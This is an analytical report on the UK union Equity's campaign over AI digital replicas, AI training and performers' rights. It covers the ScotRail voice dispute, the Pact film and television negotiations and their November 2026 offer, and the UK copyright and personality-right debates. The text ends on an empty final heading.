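# Equity UK's record on AI, performers' likenesses and copyright

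## What Equity asked for and what UK law gave performers

Equity is the UK trade union for actors and other performers. West End performers founded it in 1930, and it now has about 50,000 members, according to Equity's *Evidence to the Public Bill Committee for the Employment Rights Bill* (2024). Its members also include singers, dancers, stunt performers, puppeteers, comedians, voice artists, directors, designers and stage managers. Paul W Fleming has been general secretary since 2020. Since 2022 the union has campaigned over digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a person's face, body or voice that are realistic enough to pass for the original. It has also campaigned over AI training, in which developers use recordings, images or text to teach a model to produce similar material.

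Equity works mainly through collective agreements, contracts with employers that set minimum pay and conditions for everyone who works under them. It has agreements with all the major UK audiovisual producers and broadcasters. Some of these also provide for payments after the job ends. Between late 2017 and March 2022, the union paid performers more than £59.1 million in royalties and other secondary payments, according to *Stop AI Stealing the Show* (2022), the Equity report that opened its AI campaign. Equity's demands on AI also follow the principle that performers should be paid again when their work is reused.

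When bargaining stalls, a union can hold an indicative or a statutory ballot. An indicative ballot tests members' opinion but gives no legal cover for industrial action. UK law requires a statutory ballot before members can take protected action, and this is hard to run for actors. Under the rules in December 2024, Equity had to post ballot papers to members' homes and give employers detailed information about the workers and workplaces affected. Actors on short contracts may have moved on before the action starts. Producers also often set up a separate company for each production, so the union may not know which employer to notify. Equity told Parliament that postal balloting made it "practically impossible" to call action outside long engagements, such as some West End shows and continuing series. The practical problem is clear, though Equity had reason to overstate it because it was lobbying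 for electronic voting at the time.

An indicative ballot avoids most of this. Equity held one in December 2025, asking roughly 7,000 film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set, according to Radio Royal's *Industrial action on agenda as actors balloted by Equity* (2025). Audio artists have even less leverage. Many are genuinely self-employed, so they lack employment protections and have little ability to take industrial action, even where they depend on a handful of audiobook companies for their living.

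### The demands

Equity published *Stop AI Stealing the Show* in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. It drew partly on a survey of performing arts practitioners, which ran from 30 November 2021 to 4 January 2022 and received 430 responses. Of the respondents, 36% had seen job listings that involved AI (61% among audio artists) and 18%, or about 77 people, had done such work. Among those who had done it, 40% had done performance capture, 29% text-to-speech work, 24% voice synthesis and 24% the creation of an AI avatar. In the same group, 79% felt they had not fully understood their performers' rights before they signed the contract.

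Of all respondents, 65% thought AI threatened employment in the performing arts, as did 93% of audio artists. Among all respondents, 93% wanted a ban on AI reproducing a performance without the performer's consent, and 94% wanted rules on deepfakes. Equity does not explain how it recruited respondents, and people with a grievance about AI had more reason to answer. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how common AI work was, though it is decent evidence of what worried performers who were paying attention to AI.

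Respondents' comments show the problem more clearly than the percentages do. Performers agreed to one job, and their scans or recordings could then be used for another. One respondent had a 3D body scan for visual effects on a large production and later found out that the producers could reuse it in related media. Another took a recording job that turned out to be for voice synthesis. An AI company asked a third for 30 minutes of audio, in several narration styles, as an audition.

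Equity made six recommendations to the government and several commitments to its members. The bargaining commitments appear here together as demand 7.

1. Extend performers' rights in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 to cover AI-made imitations of a performance.
2. Strengthen moral rights, which protect a performer's non-economic interests, such as being named. The UK would do this by implementing the Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances, whose text a diplomatic conference settled in 2012.
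3. Create image rights (later usually "personality rights") that outlast death, with a register like Guernsey's, where a person can register, license and assign rights in their own persona.
4. Adopt the parts of the 2019 EU Copyright Directive that help individual creators: information on how licensees use their work and what it earns, a claim to more money when the original fee proves disproportionately low, and a right to take back work that nobody exploits.
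5. Make stronger rights for creators a key part of the National AI Strategy.
6. Research the effect of AI on the entertainment industry and on performers' rights.
7. From industry: collective agreements with AI companies, and new clauses in the film, television and radio agreements, so that digital replicas and the AI use of old performances require consent and payment, including after a performer's death.

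The Directive was a sore point. The UK had voted for it in the European Council and ministers had praised it, but in January 2020, days before the UK left the EU, the government confirmed that it had no plans to implement it.

The 2022 list has very little about AI training, but by 2025 training was at the centre of the campaign. That February, Equity wrote to the BBC, ITV, Disney and Pact, the Producers Alliance for Cinema and Television, which represents most UK film and television producers. It threatened to go to court if AI training continued to breach members' rights, according to Deadline's *UK Actors Union Threatens Court Action To BBC, ITV, Disney & Pact* (2025). In a later open letter to Pact, performers complained that producers had scanned thousands of them without informed consent, according to Televisual's *Actors call on Pact for AI protections*. They also described protection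 over training as a red line. The letter had 1,472 signatures when 4RFV, a broadcasting news site, covered it. The Morning Star reported that delegates at the union's 2025 conference also resolved to seek personality rights and firmer enforcement of data protection law, and to oppose a text and data mining exception, which would let AI companies copy protected works for computer analysis without the owner's permission.

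8. No AI training on members' performances or personal data without their consent.
9. No text and data mining exception in UK copyright law.

### The law a performer could use

Under the performers' rights in the 1988 Act, nobody may record a live performance without the performer's consent, and the performer can control what happens to the recording afterwards, including who copies it. These rights protect recordings. When a voice model generates a new sentence in an actor's voice, the result is arguably neither a recording of a live performance nor a copy of an old recording, but an imitation, which the Act does not prohibit.

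Equity adopted a proposal by Mathilde Pavis, a legal scholar at the University of Exeter, for Parliament to amend section 182 so that synthesising a live performance counts as recording it, and section 182A so that synthesising a recording counts as copying it. Alternatively, Parliament could create a separate right over the reproduction of performances. Equity was not entirely consistent about the existing law. It called the law "uncertain" and then, a few lines later, said AI imitations were clearly outside the Act, without citing a judgment for either view. The government later moved towards the union's reading. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledged that copyright and performers' rights are inadequate against digital replicas.

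In principle, performers' rights cover AI training, because they cover the copying of recordings and a developer normally has to copy recordings to train a model on them. This helps explain why Equity could threaten to sue over training under existing law while asking Parliament for new law on imitations. A performer would still have to prove that the copying took place, and would need to have kept their rights. Some survey respondents had signed theirs away or had received contracts that asked them to.

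Moral rights give screen actors little extra protection because in the UK they cover only the sound of an audiovisual performance. Performers must also assert their right to be named, and Equity could only urge agents to include that assertion in contracts.

Passing off is the common-law claim against a business that misrepresents its goods or services as connected with someone else. The claimant must show goodwill, a misrepresentation and damage, so the claim mostly helps people who are already well known, a limit the government acknowledged in its 2026 report. A voice artist heard by millions but not known by name would struggle to meet these requirements.

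Data protection law looks more promising for ordinary members, because it does not depend on fame. A recognisable face or voice is personal data. Lewis Silkin's *Equity releases AI toolkit for performers as part of its campaign* (2023), a law firm's note for brands, pointed to the right to have personal data erased as an option for performers who have no clear remedy in copyright. People can also demand to know what data an organisation holds about them.

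Performers' remaining protection is contract. Equity's 2023 toolkit contains sample clauses on performance cloning and a template letter asking for the removal of content. The toolkit rather undercuts the 2022 report's claim that performers could not form contracts to authorise digital replicas until the law recognised a right in them. Performers can and do make such contracts, but a contract binds only the people who sign it, and a performer with little bargaining power may sign a bad one.

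The UK has no general right to one's own image or voice. Jennifer Cass, a partner at the law firm Dentons, told BBC News' *Stop using my voice* that there was "no protection for image and voice in the UK". This slightly overstates the gap, given the partial remedies above, but it is fair for a performer whose case fits none of them. In March 2026, a House of Lords committee was still drawing attention to the lack of a robust personality right, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026).

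### Gayanne Potter and ScotRail

In 2021 Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice artist, recorded scripts for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish company that sells synthetic voices. She says she understood that the recordings were for accessibility and e-learning software. Two years later she came across "Iona", a Scottish text-to-speech voice, on ReadSpeaker's website, where the company marketed it with a picture of a red-haired woman in a glen. Potter was certain the voice was hers. In May 2025 she learned that ScotRail, Scotland's publicly owned train operator, was using Iona for announcements on its trains.

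ReadSpeaker said Potter had agreed to the use of her voice. Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice* (2025), which carried a Sky News report, said the company cited a "very clear contract" that allowed it to use synthesised voices for businesses. Sky had also seen correspondence in which ReadSpeaker appeared to assure Potter's agents that it would never sell the recordings to anyone else. The dispute was therefore about how far her consent went. Selling a voice model is arguably different from selling the recordings used to make it, and a court might have had to decide whether that difference mattered. Liam Budd, Equity's official for recorded media, argued that companies should not create replicas under contracts that predate generative AI or were not written for that purpose.

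Potter tried data protection law, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, told her that the case was outside its jurisdiction because ReadSpeaker controlled the data. The regulator did not decide whether the company had complied with the law. Her lawyers had also been writing to ReadSpeaker, which maintained that it had "comprehensively addressed" her concerns several times. ScotRail said at first that the dispute was between her and the supplier, and that it had no plans to drop the voice.

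Political pressure brought quicker results. Within days, Conservative member Sandesh Gulhane asked in the Scottish Parliament whether this was how the government supported actors. First Minister John Swinney replied that ScotRail was working to put it right, Bussey (2025) reported on 5 June in *Company forced to fix AI train announcer*. Transport Scotland, the government's transport agency, later said that ScotRail would bring in another voice "as soon as practicable", according to BBC News' *ScotRail to replace controversial AI voice on trains*.

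*ScotRail launches new AI announcer* (Claridge, 2025) reported that the replacement, another AI voice, arrived in December 2025. This time the operator used one of its own employees, Vannessa Sloan, who recorded words, sounds and station names over 18 studio sessions. ScotRail planned to extend the new voice to the rest of its trains during 2026. Potter's voice was nearly off the railway, but ReadSpeaker was still offering it for sale as Iona, according to Russell, in *ScotRail has new AI announcer after 'stolen voice' row*. Potter told the BBC that she had few legal options, because the contract predated modern voice cloning and the company was in Sweden. The publicity and Equity's backing got a result from ScotRail, a customer that answers to ministers, but the same pressure seems unlikely to work on a private company.

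### Briony Monroe and Tilly Norwood

Briony Monroe, a 28-year-old Scottish actor, had much less evidence than Potter, who knew that she had made recordings for the company concerned. The production studio Particle6 created Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer, which is an AI-generated character not meant to be any particular real person. Performers objected loudly in 2025. Far Out's *Equity condemns AI-actor Tilly Norwood* reported that Shannon Sailing, an Equity organiser, called Norwood a tool made up of performers' work and questioned whether those performers had consented.

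Monroe believes that some of that material was of her. In *I believe my face was used to create an AI actress*, she told STV News that Norwood's appearance changes from clip to clip, and that one medieval-themed picture on Instagram looked strikingly like her. Particle6 denied this, saying that it had developed the character from scratch, had not used Monroe's "likeness, image, voice, or personal data", and would never use a performer's likeness without consent and pay.

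The public evidence for the claim is weak, though the claim could still be true. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that social media users saw Monroe in the character, but also Florence Pugh. A model trained on many faces could produce a near match for someone by chance or because that person's pictures were in the training data, and nobody can tell which by looking at the result. Passing off would also be a poor fit, since Particle6 presents Norwood as an invented character and Monroe is not famous. Equity took legal advice on Monroe's behalf, but no lawsuit, settlement or disclosure about the character's origins has come to light since.

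Monroe lacked information, and to get it Equity turned to the subject access request, a demand under data protection law to be told what personal data an organisation holds about you. An organisation normally has a month to answer, and can extend that for complex requests. Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent* reported that in late 2025 Fleming announced plans to have tens of thousands of actors send such requests to technology companies and producers. A single request is routine office work, but thousands arriving together would be a serious expense, which was presumably part of the attraction for a union that finds it so hard to call a strike.

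It is less clear how much the actors would learn. A producer that has scanned an actor on set should be able to find the scan under the actor's name. But a developer with a vast collection of unlabelled video may not know who is in it, and one that used another developer's model may hold no training data. There is no known mass filing, nor any known account of what individual requests produced.

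## The film and television agreement with Pact

Equity's agreements with Pact cover actors, stunt performers, singers and dancers on most UK film and television productions. Fleming puts the share at 90%. The two sides last negotiated the agreements in 2021, the year before *Stop AI Stealing the Show*, and The Canary (2026) reported that they still had no AI protections in June 2026. Actors who wanted to limit how their scans were used therefore had to negotiate those limits in their individual contracts, and few actors have the bargaining power to insist on them.

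### Eighteen months of talks

Talks on new terms began in 2024, and at first both sides seemed relaxed. Entertainment Partners, a film and television payroll company, reported that Fleming thought relations with Pact were solid. The negotiators planned to meet every fortnight and hoped to sign a deal by the end of September.

AI was one of many subjects Equity raised. The union also wanted suitable hair and make-up provision for performers of all ethnicities, and it objected to "special stipulations", through which American studios and streamers offered performers more money in return for exceptions to terms such as holiday and sick pay. Producers might use the same tactic to get exceptions to AI clauses.

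Equity lodged its AI claim in 2024. In an open letter to Pact in June 2025, ahead of a meeting on the 25th, performers said that Pact had still not presented a formal counter-claim. 4RFV reported that the signatories also said they would not accept any deal without "key protections" over the use of their personal data to train AI systems and create AI-generated performances. This fairly precise promise became awkward in November 2026.

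By December 2025 Equity and Pact had made progress on some of the AI terms. *AI in Film and TV*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, named synthetic performers and AI training as the areas where Equity still had concerns. Equity wanted to stop producers, content owners and any third party from using performers' data for AI training without informed consent, according to Screen Daily.

This is a lot to ask of a producer. A producer can promise not to train a model itself, and can write the same promise into its contracts with broadcasters and streamers, but it has little power over a technology company that copies the finished film from the internet. Pact objected more generally that the future of AI was too uncertain for the forward-looking protection Equity wanted. Performers could see that uncertainty as a reason for protection, because the recordings they make now will still exist when the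 technology has changed.

### The December 2025 ballot

Equity held its indicative ballot from 4 to 18 December. It asked film and television members whether they were "prepared to refuse to be digitally scanned on set to secure AI protections". Members who had worked under a Pact agreement since 2021 could vote. C21Media's *UK performers prepared to take industrial action over AI in landslide vote* and IBC put the electorate at 7,732, while Screen Daily gave 7,746. Turnout was 75.1%, or about 5,800 people, and 99.6% of those who voted said yes.

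The 99.6% yes vote is limited evidence of how much members cared, because they risked nothing by voting yes and the question did not mention what might happen to an actor who refused a scan. The turnout is better evidence. Equity had never balloted this whole section of its membership before, and three in four responded within two weeks.

The ballot was only indicative, so an actor who refused a scan afterwards would have acted alone, and the producer might have treated the refusal as a breach of contract. The next step was a statutory ballot on what UK law calls action short of a strike. In its 2024 evidence to Parliament, Equity had complained about the "immense cost" of such ballots, particularly because the mandates expire. A union could win a vote but lose its mandate before a production worth disrupting had begun.

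The threat to refuse scans was also narrow. It could delay expensive work on a film full of visual effects, but it would not affect a kitchen-sink drama that involved no scanning. Fleming directed part of his message at the American streamers as well as at Pact. He wanted terms that would "build on, not merely replicate" what SAG-AFTRA won after its 2023 strike.

### The producers' case

Pact replied that most productions do not scan their casts, and that producers who do, for example on productions with special effects, were doing so many years before generative AI. It told Screen Daily that producers inform the cast when and why they are scanning them, most commonly for editing, and follow the law on how they treat and store the scans. Pact also said it had offered Equity terms on AI consistent with those in other countries. On the day the ballot opened, Pact described the negotiations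 as "constructive" overall in a notice to its members (Rumney, 2025, *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI*).

Pact's account could be consistent with the open letter's complaint about thousands of scans without informed consent. A minority of productions can employ thousands of performers between them, and a production can tell an actor about a scan without asking permission early enough for the actor to refuse. Neither statement included figures on what performers had signed, so it is hard to say how common the problem was.

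Pact had a reasonable point about consistency, since a producer that hires actors in several countries would rather follow one set of rules. But it exaggerated in describing the existing safeguards as "already proven to protect actors around the world" in December 2025, because the SAG-AFTRA post-strike terms that Fleming kept citing were only about two years old.

Adrian Wootton, chief executive of the British Film Commission, which promotes the UK as a place to make films, stayed neutral. He called the matter "very complex", urged both sides to exhaust negotiation first and said the commission would liaise with them.

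### From the January offer to the November one

Pact had until Monday 19 January 2026 to respond, and it sent new wording on AI late that day. The two sides met on the Tuesday and agreed to keep negotiating, according to BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026). Fleming said the ballot had "focused the minds of producers". It probably did help, since the improved offer arrived within about a month of the vote, after 18 months of talks had ended in what Fleming called a stalemate. But Fleming had an interest in crediting the ballot, and Pact had already promised in December to keep the dialogue open.

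Fleming also said the January offer did not cover everything Equity had asked for. The union continued to threaten a statutory ballot, with the aim of taking action on upcoming productions.

A final deal took another ten months. In April, Equity sent a delegation to Los Angeles, where it attended negotiating meetings and held separate talks with producers who work under the Pact agreement. In June, SAG-AFTRA members approved a new contract with detailed AI terms, and Equity responded that it would "accept no less than the global industry standard", according to Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries* (2026). The contract weakened Pact's position because Pact had defended its earlier offer by pointing to what actors received in other countries, and American actors were now about to receive more.

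Equity and Pact announced a three-year offer in mid-November 2026. Almost 8,000 members could vote on it, and the union recommended that they accept. Fleming said it was the first time all featured artists and stunt performers could vote on their terms. Voting closed at noon on 30 November. If members approved the agreement, it would run from January 2027 to 31 December 2029.

### The AI terms

Equity confirmed in its public summary that the offer protects performers' digital likenesses, but gave few details. Most of the public details come from The Guardian's report, which EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) summarised.

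The consent term is probably the most useful one for performers. Producers would need permission for each project in which they use a digital replica, and could no longer rely on what Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026) calls "blanket consent". This would address the complaint of the 2022 survey respondent whose body scan the producers could reuse. How much the term protects performers will depend largely on what counts as a project, which the press accounts do not define. A sequel looks like a new project, but a trailer or reshoots may not.

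Producers would also have to pay performers when they use the replicas. The reports do not give a rate. A replica can save a producer studio time, travel and crew costs as well as an actor's fee, so both sides could gain, depending on the rate. But if the rate is well below what the actor would have earned by turning up, producers will have a reason to use the replica simply because it is cheaper.

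Access to a performer's data would be limited to people with a legitimate business need, and the producer would be the first to judge which needs are legitimate. This partly addresses the open letter's complaint that performers did not know how producers were storing and processing their data. Fewer people could open the file, but the limit would not in itself tell the performer who could open it.

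Under the strike clause, producers could not use a replica during a strike "in any circumstance where consent is required for such use". Without such a rule, a producer could finish an actor's scenes with a replica while the actor was on strike, which would take away much of the strike's force. The ban would not cover any uses the agreement allows without consent, though the reports do not list any. The clause is also less useful to Equity than to a union that can readily call its members out on strike.

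The last term is a set of safeguards that "prioritise human creativity in the industry", according to *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026). Of the terms made public, this one bears most directly on synthetic performers such as Tilly Norwood, and it is the vaguest. A producer could say that it generally prefers human actors and still cast a synthetic one. Unless the full text includes something firmer, such as a duty to tell the union first, an actor who lost a part would probably struggle to prove a breach.

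Even with these weaknesses, the terms would cover an actor who has one line and no agent and would struggle to get a producer to accept the toolkit's sample clauses.

### What Equity did not get

Equity told members that the offer does not explicitly protect their performances from being used to train AI systems, according to EconoTimes. The union had sought informed consent for that use. Performers would have to rely on their performers' rights and data protection law instead.

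The consent clause may help a little when someone trains a model specifically to imitate one actor, because the result is a replica and a producer would need permission to use it on a project. The clause is much less likely to help when an actor's work is one item among millions in the training data of a general video model. The output might not resemble that actor at all, so there would be no replica requiring consent.

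Equity called training a red line in 2025, then recommended a deal that does not cover it. The offer does at least address the other half of the signatories' demand, on AI-generated performances. In the statement on the deal that Creamer quotes, Fleming does not mention training or explain why the union changed its position.

One reason may be that the rest of the package would have been hard for Equity to turn down over one clause, especially if the alternative was a statutory ballot. Minimum fees on films with budgets above £50 million would rise by 24.1% over three years, including 17% in the first year. The rise would be 13.5% for films between £30 million and £50 million, and 9% for television, or a little under 3% a year. The agreement would cover 10 years of television use instead of 15, so performers would receive secondary payments sooner. For self-taped auditions, performers would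 get at least 72 hours' notice and scripts of no more than six pages. The package also includes new provisions on bullying and sexual harassment, on casting disabled artists in disabled roles, and on hair and make-up.

The press accounts also do not mention any duty to delete a replica once a project is over. It is unclear whether Equity pressed for one in these talks, but the omission matters because a scan can outlast both the production and the company that made it. Without deletion, performers rely on the consent and access rules to protect them for as long as the file exists. Each performer could still ask for erasure individually under data protection law.

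Fleming called the result "the best AI provisions in the business". If he meant British film and television, the comparison is a weak one, because the agreement this deal would replace had no AI provisions. The consent, payment and strike terms are a real improvement on that. The claim is hard to accept for the whole industry, because the deal omits the protection Equity itself had treated as essential. Outsiders also cannot check the claim properly without the full wording, because the strength of the provisions depends heavily on what a "project" is and when a producer needs consent.

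No organised opposition to the offer from members or agents had come to light by the time voting closed. The performers who complained publicly about slow progress in 2025 blamed Pact, and so did Fleming, who said after the ballot that "the ball is in their court". Equity lodged its AI claim in 2024, but the new terms would not start until January 2027. The delay left performers who worked under the Pact agreement in the meantime without collective rules on their scans.

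### The agreement for Welsh-language television

Equity had already secured AI terms in a smaller agreement. On 8 June 2026 its members in Wales approved a contract with Teledwyr Annibynnol Cymru (TAC), the trade body for Welsh independent television producers. The contract covers productions commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. The vote was unanimous, according to Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*, and the contract raised minimum fees by 7.5% from July 2025.

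The Welsh agreement's AI clause requires prior informed consent and "appropriate contractual safeguards" before anyone digitally recreates, reuses or exploits a performer's voice, likeness or performance. This wording is broad enough for a performer to argue that feeding a recording to an AI model reuses or exploits the performance. If that is right, the agreement would cover at least some of the training that the Pact offer leaves out. TAC's members might well disagree, and the reported summary does not explicitly mention training.

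The Welsh S4C agreement also complicates one of Equity's claims about the Pact deal. In November, Equity described that deal as the first ever collective AI protections for performers in UK film and television, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers*. The Welsh agreement came five months earlier and covers television. In June, Equity had said more cautiously that it believed the Welsh agreement was one of the first of its kind in Britain. Neither agreement offered performers AI protection at the end of 2025. The Welsh agreement expires on 31 December 2027, two years before the proposed Pact agreement would end, which will give Equity a chance to ask TAC for an explicit training clause.

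## The campaigns to change copyright and likeness law

The Pact offer does not cover AI training, so performers who object to such training still depend on copyright law and their performers' rights. In December 2024 the government proposed to loosen copyright law for AI developers. Equity and most of the British creative sector opposed the proposal, and the government has since backed away from it. The campaign for personality rights, which is more specific to Equity, has attracted a lot of support, but Parliament has not legislated.

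### The opt-out proposal

UK copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. The previous government proposed a wider exception in 2022 but never legislated for it. Equity's audio committee wrote to Dean Russell, then the new minister for enterprise and markets, to object to the proposal. The committee warned that third parties could mine any publicly available video or sound recording for free and use it to generate AI content, according to The Stage's *Government urged to rethink catastrophic data mining exemption plans*.

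The Labour government reopened the question with a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It offered four options:

- leave the law as it was;
- require a licence in all cases;
- allow commercial text and data mining without permission;
- allow it unless the rights holder opts out, and make developers more open about their training data.

Ministers preferred the opt-out and argued that "the status quo cannot continue". Under their plan, a developer could train a commercial model on anything it had lawful access to, unless the rights holder had expressly reserved their rights. A rights holder who opted out could then try to sell a licence.

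Opting out might work for a newspaper, which controls its own website. It is much less use to actors, because clips of their work sit on sites they do not run and the producer usually owns the film, so they may have no practical way to reserve any rights. BECS, the British Equity Collecting Society, called opt-outs "unworkable in practice" in *The government published its long awaited report on copyright and AI yesterday*. The plan also threatened Equity's legal strategy. In February 2025 the union was warning producers and broadcasters that it might sue over AI training. If ministers had applied the exception to performers' rights as well as copyright, Equity would have lost much of the basis for such a claim.

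Technology companies argued that the UK's AI sector would fall behind without a broad exception. Some AI and research respondents even opposed the opt-out because other countries allowed more. The UK Government report supports their point about competition, as it predicts that most training will happen wherever the law is most permissive. But this also weakens the case for an exception, which might attract little training if developers can already train elsewhere. A strict UK law would likewise do little to stop a developer abroad from copying a British actor's films.

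There is little evidence on the economic effects of weakening copyright. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) found little to show that it would significantly expand the AI sector. The committee compared the creative industries' £124 billion contribution to the economy in 2023 with the AI sector's £11.8 billion in 2024, but these figures do not show how much a copyright exception would add to one sector and take from the other. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option.

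### The Data (Use and Access) Act

While the consultation was open, the dispute moved to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, proposed amendments to reinforce the application of existing copyright law to AI models and make developers disclose which copyright works they had trained on. Disclosure would have given performers some of the information that Briony Monroe lacked. An actor could have checked a list of films for those they had appeared in, although the list would not have shown whether a model had learned their face.

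More than 400 people from the creative industries signed a letter to the Prime Minister supporting the amendments. AI founders, investors and some academics replied with a letter calling the amendments "a serious threat to the UK's potential to lead in AI". They wanted the government to settle the matter through its consultation. The Lords voted for versions of the amendments several times, but the Commons rejected them, and the Act passed in June 2025 without a duty on developers to disclose their training data.

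The Act did require the government to publish, by a set deadline, an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The report had to cover developers' access to works, transparency, technical controls, licensing and enforcement. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) attributes this requirement to the creative industries' overwhelming rejection of the opt-out.

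At the end of 2025, the law on AI training was the same as before the consultation, but the government's position had changed. By September 2025, Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy was telling MPs that the government no longer had a preferred option.

The report of 18 March 2026 confirmed that a broad copyright exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", citing the consultation responses, gaps in the evidence and fast changes in AI and in other countries' law. Less than two weeks earlier, the Lords committee had asked ministers to rule the exception out, but they did not. The law firm Osborne Clarke said that all options remain open. On transparency, the government proposed to develop best practice with industry and monitor other countries' rules before deciding whether to legislate. The exception that Equity opposes is therefore not going ahead for now, but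 a future minister could revive it.

### How much of the retreat was Equity's doing

Equity probably contributed little to the government's retreat from the opt-out. The union did not claim credit for it, and a Morning Star article putting Equity's case to the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of UK unions, attributed it to a "huge backlash". The consultation drew 11,520 responses. Most respondents rejected the opt-out, and many individuals, including performers, used or adapted template letters circulated by interested organisations. Equity may have prompted some of these responses, but the government's overview does not record whose templates people used.

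Kidron was the main figure in Parliament. Elton John and Paul McCartney brought the publicity, and the Music Publishers Association published the letter with 400 signatories. News publishers and the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, an alliance of creative-industry bodies, also campaigned. The opt-out would probably have met much the same resistance without Equity.

Officials and parliamentarians have not singled out Equity for credit either. The overview of the government's report does not attribute the change to any campaign group. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee that scrutinises the culture department, refers to relief among "many across the creative industries" in the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026), but does not name the union.

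Equity's more distinctive contribution was to press for performers' own consent. A studio or record company can oppose a copyright exception, then license its catalogue to an AI developer and keep the money. Defeating the exception helps performers only if they kept their rights or have a contract that pays them. The Lords committee recognised part of this problem and urged the government to explore ways to get licensing money to individual creators. The government has proposed not to intervene in the licensing market for now, so performers have not yet gained much from the copyright victory.

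### What a personality right would do

Equity wants a right that attaches to the person rather than to a recording. It would cover physical appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Including movement matters to dancers and stunt performers, whose faces an audience may never see.

Professional performers would get a property right, which they could license for agreed uses and periods. For example, a games company could license an actor's voice for one game for three years. It would need another licence to use the voice in a sequel or after the three years ended. Such a time limit could also make up for a gap in the Pact offer. Inquisitr, citing Deadline, reported that Equity had failed to obtain safeguards on deleting digital replicas.

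Everyone else would get a right to object to unauthorised digital replicas of themselves and to false attributions, such as an advert that presents a synthetic voice as theirs. Under Equity's motion to the TUC, *Motion 64 New rights to address AI-generated digital replicas*, people could enforce these rights through notice-and-takedown, in which a person asks a platform to remove the material, and could claim compensation for commercial uses. The motion also proposed that unions support licensing through their existing collective bargaining.

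The proposal would have helped Monroe more than copyright law does. The right would apply to a model's output, so she would not have had to prove that a developer trained the model on her pictures. She would still have had to show that Tilly Norwood was a replica of her. Particle6 could have answered that any resemblance was accidental, and Equity's outline does not settle whether an accidental likeness would count. Gayanne Potter's case is harder because she had signed a contract. A fixed-term licence might have ended the sale of her voice, but Parliament would have to decide whether a new right could override old agreements.

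It is also unclear whether the right would continue after death, as Equity wanted in 2022. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, planned a bill in September 2026 to ban "digital twins" made without explicit consent, and listed dead people as a possible exemption. Onwurah explains in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* that her proposal also covers the profiles that technology companies build from people's clicks and purchases, which goes well beyond performers' replicas.

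### Objections to the right

A broad likeness right could catch satire, journalism and biography. According to Freiberger, in *16,000 SAG-AFTRA Members Demand Congress Crack Down on AI Fakes*, the American digital rights group Public Knowledge has warned that the current draft of the NO FAKES bill in Congress risks suppressing satire and protected speech. The concern applies in the UK too, especially if the right covers mannerisms. If a documentary used a replica to reconstruct a politician's private meeting, the politician might object because the result was embarrassing. Notice-and-takedown adds to the risk, since a cautious platform may remove a lawful parody to avoid a dispute.

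Equity's motion partly answers this by giving the public a right to object to "harmful" replicas. But a politician could reasonably call an effective parody harmful. Parliament would do better to write express exceptions for parody, news reporting and biography, as copyright law already does for parody and news. Equity has its own reason to support these exceptions because its members include comedians.

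John Enser, a copyright lawyer at the firm CMS, told reporters that anyone who makes a deepfake from an actor's voice has "probably infringed someone's IP rights", but those rights might belong to a film studio. The actor would then depend on the studio to act, and the studio might have no reason to, particularly if it made the replica itself. Enser also said performers had "no direct protections" against replicas and would need a new law to get them. His point about ownership supports a right that belongs to the performer from the start.

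It also shows how that right could fail. If performers can transfer it, producers can demand it in the contract, leaving performers no better protected than before. The Lords committee said new protections must give performers "clear control over commercial exploitation of their identity". A performer who had sold the whole right would not have that control. Equity's answer is to limit each licence and use collective agreements to stop producers from demanding more. This would help screen actors in unionised productions more than audio artists, who often negotiate alone. A statutory ban on selling the whole right would give stronger protection. Some stars might resent losing that option, but their agents could negotiate generous licences instead.

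Some of the worst replicas are already illegal. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share intimate deepfakes without consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added an offence of creating them, but it was not in force in October 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya's *When AI impersonates* (2025). It has since taken effect and is the main change in the law on replicas since the end of 2025. Equity cannot credit this change to its personality rights campaign. Andrea Simon, director of the End Violence Against Women Coalition, said in the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* that her organisation had successfully campaigned for the offence.

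A personality right would still be useful despite the overlap. CMS notes that many replicas made without consent fall outside the intimate-image offences, and gives the example of an allegedly unauthorised recreation of Stephen Fry's voice for narration. A civil right could let someone in Fry's position claim compensation. Simon argued that victims should not have to find abusive material, report it and battle platforms to remove it, but the notice-and-takedown system in Equity's plan would leave most of that work to them.

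In 2024 a cross-party parliamentary group on music called for a personality right. Nick Eziefula and Andrew Wilson-Bushell of the law firm Simkins wrote in *APPG on Music report calls for new UK 'personality right'* (2024) that the proposal deserved significant weight, but that Parliament should not rush it or consider it only in terms of deepfakes. They cited Rihanna's dispute with the retailer Topshop, which long predates generative AI. A law written only for AI replicas could leave a celebrity without control over an ordinary photograph on a T-shirt. However, a narrow law might have an advantage, because a general image right would affect far more businesses and face more opposition.

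### The November 2026 letter

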